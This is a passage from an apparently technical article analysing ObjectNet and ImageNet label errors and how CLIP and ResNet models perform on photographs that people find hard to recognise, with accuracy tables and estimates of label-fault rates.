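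The researchers' choice of photographs probably makes ObjectNet look easier than it is. They used all 50 ImageNet validation pictures in each class, but only those ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear. That would exclude many of the dark, hidden or blurred objects that Borji noticed. Cropping also removed the clutter around the objects.

After the experiment, the researchers removed 85 of the 2,500 ObjectNet photographs and 144 of the ImageNet ones. Some had wrong labels, bad crops or unrecognisable objects, and others had been shown to the same worker twice. They therefore removed at most 3.4% of the ObjectNet photographs as mislabelled or unrecognisable, but the 2,500 were already a selection of clear photographs.

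The laboratory result has the same limitation, and only about 100 of its photographs came from ObjectNet. Even if people recognised all of them, as many as 3% of similar photographs could be unrecognisable, because a sample of that size could contain none of the unrecognisable ones.

### CLIP on the photographs that people find hard

Mayo and colleagues also tested dozens of models on the same cropped photographs. They first fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for ResNet-152 and the best CLIP model, with the photographs grouped by minimum viewing time.

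| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-152, ImageNet | ResNet-152, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 93.8 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| 50 ms | 96.4 | 83.8 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| 100 ms | 93.7 | 68.7 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| 150 ms | 86.8 | 60.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 |
| 250 ms | 78.5 | 46.0 | 89.2 | 80.5 |
| 10 s | 72.7 | 30.7 | 73.9 | 70.1 |
| All photographs | 90.3 | 64.5 | 92.0 | 86.9 |

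These figures compare ImageNet and ObjectNet on the same classes, unlike the published scores of CLIP and its successors. ResNet-152 drops by 25.8 points and CLIP by 5.1, so CLIP recovers about 80% of ResNet-152's drop. ResNet-152's drop is much smaller than the 2019 drop, as expected with clear, cropped objects and only 50 classes. Even so, it may be slightly overstated. The ImageNet test pictures come from the validation set, and the fine-tuning used pictures from both the training and validation sets. If the fine-tuning and test pictures overlapped, ResNet-152's ImageNet score is too high.

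ResNet-152's drop is concentrated in the photographs that people also find hard. Its accuracy falls by 8.3 points on the easiest group and 42.0 on the hardest, while CLIP's falls by 1.5 and 3.8. CLIP therefore recovers 91% of ResNet-152's drop on the hardest group, but that group has so few photographs that CLIP's drop could easily be several points larger or smaller.

Other models with high ImageNet scores do worse on these photographs. SWSL-ResNeXt-101, a network trained partly on Instagram pictures, beats CLIP by 3.1 points across all the ImageNet photographs, but it scores 57.4% on the hardest ObjectNet photographs, compared with CLIP's 70.1%.

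For CLIP, model size also matters most on the hard photographs. The small ViT-B/32 model scores 88.9% on the easiest ObjectNet group and 33.6% on the hardest, barely above ResNet-152. The larger ViT-L/14, trained on the same data, scores 97.4% and 70.1%. Mayo and colleagues found that the other model families, unlike CLIP, closed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet mainly on easy photographs as they grew.

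CLIP makes about a third of its ObjectNet mistakes on the 14% of photographs that people need longest to recognise. Most of those mistakes are probably real failures, since people in the laboratory recognised nearly all such photographs when they had 10 seconds. But if the laboratory's ObjectNet photographs were a representative sample, only about 14 of them would have belonged to this group.

It is less clear what makes a photograph slow to recognise. Slow photographs more often have untypical objects, poor lighting or something blocking the object. Mayo and colleagues used the *ImageNet-X* labels to look for a link between recognition speed and 16 factors, including pose and background, but found no clear pattern. Annotators marked pose as a factor in 21% of the fastest ImageNet pictures and 23% of the slowest. This fits the idea that unusual poses trouble people less than they trouble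 networks, but ImageNet has few poses as extreme as ObjectNet's.

### Photographs that CLIP gets wrong in every view

There seems to be no full relabelling of ObjectNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) comes closest to measuring the label error rate, but it covers only photographs from ImageNet-Hard. Taesiri and colleagues built this collection from pictures for which CLIP misclassified all 324 views. CLIP misclassified every view of 6.9% of the ObjectNet overlap photographs.

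When CLIP fails on a photograph, the photograph may be hard or its label may be wrong. Taesiri and colleagues tried to remove the mislabelled photographs. One of the researchers flagged 3,133 pictures from all the source datasets as doubtful. Three students then checked every flagged picture, and another 38 checked 50 each. The researchers then discarded 2,280 pictures, but still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

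Guo's results suggest a much higher rate of wrong labels for the ObjectNet photographs. A volunteer who saw no model's answers marked each label in a sample of ImageNet-Hard pictures as correct, wrong or unclear. Of the 32 ObjectNet photographs whose labels the volunteer marked correct or wrong, 66% were marked wrong (95% confidence interval 50 to 81%). Guo also had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge all the ObjectNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard. Both called the label wrong in 36% of cases. They caught only 60% of the labels that the volunteer considered wrong, so 36% may be too low.

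Guo acknowledges that "wrong" can mean something different here. ObjectNet's labels come from the photographers, so the volunteer may have rejected a correct label on an object that nobody could recognise. ImageNet-Hard also uses ImageNet's class names, and the instructions required the object to fit the exact class. An ordinary dining chair could therefore count as mislabelled because it fits none of ImageNet's specific chair classes.

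CLIP always failed on 6.9% of the overlap photographs. If the same rates apply to all of these, the share of overlap photographs with a fault is 2.5% using the 36% rate and 4.5% using the 66% rate. Probably more of the photographs that CLIP got right in at least one view also have faults. On ImageNet, Guo found that when CLIP's answer for a mislabelled picture didn't match the label in the standard view, it matched in some other view about three-quarters of the time.

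Such faults can't affect much more than 11.8% of ObjectNet's photographs, the share that Perception Encoder gets wrong, because a model can match a wrong label only by luck or when the label names something similar. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Models can still score close to 90% on ImageNet, partly because they can learn the same labelling habits from its training pictures, which they can't do for ObjectNet.

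### Label faults as a share of the remaining errors

The importance of label faults depends on how accurate a model is. Let *e* be the share of photographs that have a wrong label or show an unrecognisable object, and *A* the model's accuracy. If the model gets every faulty photograph wrong, then

share of errors due to faults = *e* / (1 − *A*)

The table uses two assumed values of *e*, 2% and 5%. The 2% value is slightly below the lower estimate from Guo's data, and 5% would mean that every mistake in the 2019 human pilot came from a faulty photograph.

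| Model | ObjectNet accuracy | Errors | Share due to faults, assuming 2% | Share due to faults, assuming 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 32.6 | 67.4 | 3% | 7% |
| CLIP | 72.3 | 27.7 | 7% | 18% |
| BASIC | 82.3 | 17.7 | 11% | 28% |
| Perception Encoder | 88.2 | 11.8 | 17% | 42% |

These shares are upper limits for each assumed rate, because a model may guess some of the faulty photographs correctly. If 5% of the photographs are faulty, Perception Encoder would be right on 88.2 of every 95 sound photographs, or 92.8%. Its errors on sound photographs would make up 6.8% of the dataset, and some could come from near-synonymous classes.

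The same pattern appears in real data from ImageNet, where people have checked the labels. Guo found that wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes and 42% of the mistakes made by the most accurate ImageNet-trained network in the study. Among the pictures that all 66 ImageNet-trained networks got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. The last few points of accuracy on ObjectNet may likewise depend more on whether its labels are correct than on how good the models are.

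Faulty photographs explain very little of the original drop. Even if 5% of ObjectNet's photographs are faulty, removing them would raise ResNet-101's accuracy only from 32.6% to 34.3%. CLIP's would rise from 72.3% to 76.1%, almost matching its ImageNet score of 76.2%. But correcting ImageNet's labels would probably raise that score too, so the match wouldn't show that CLIP's drop had disappeared.
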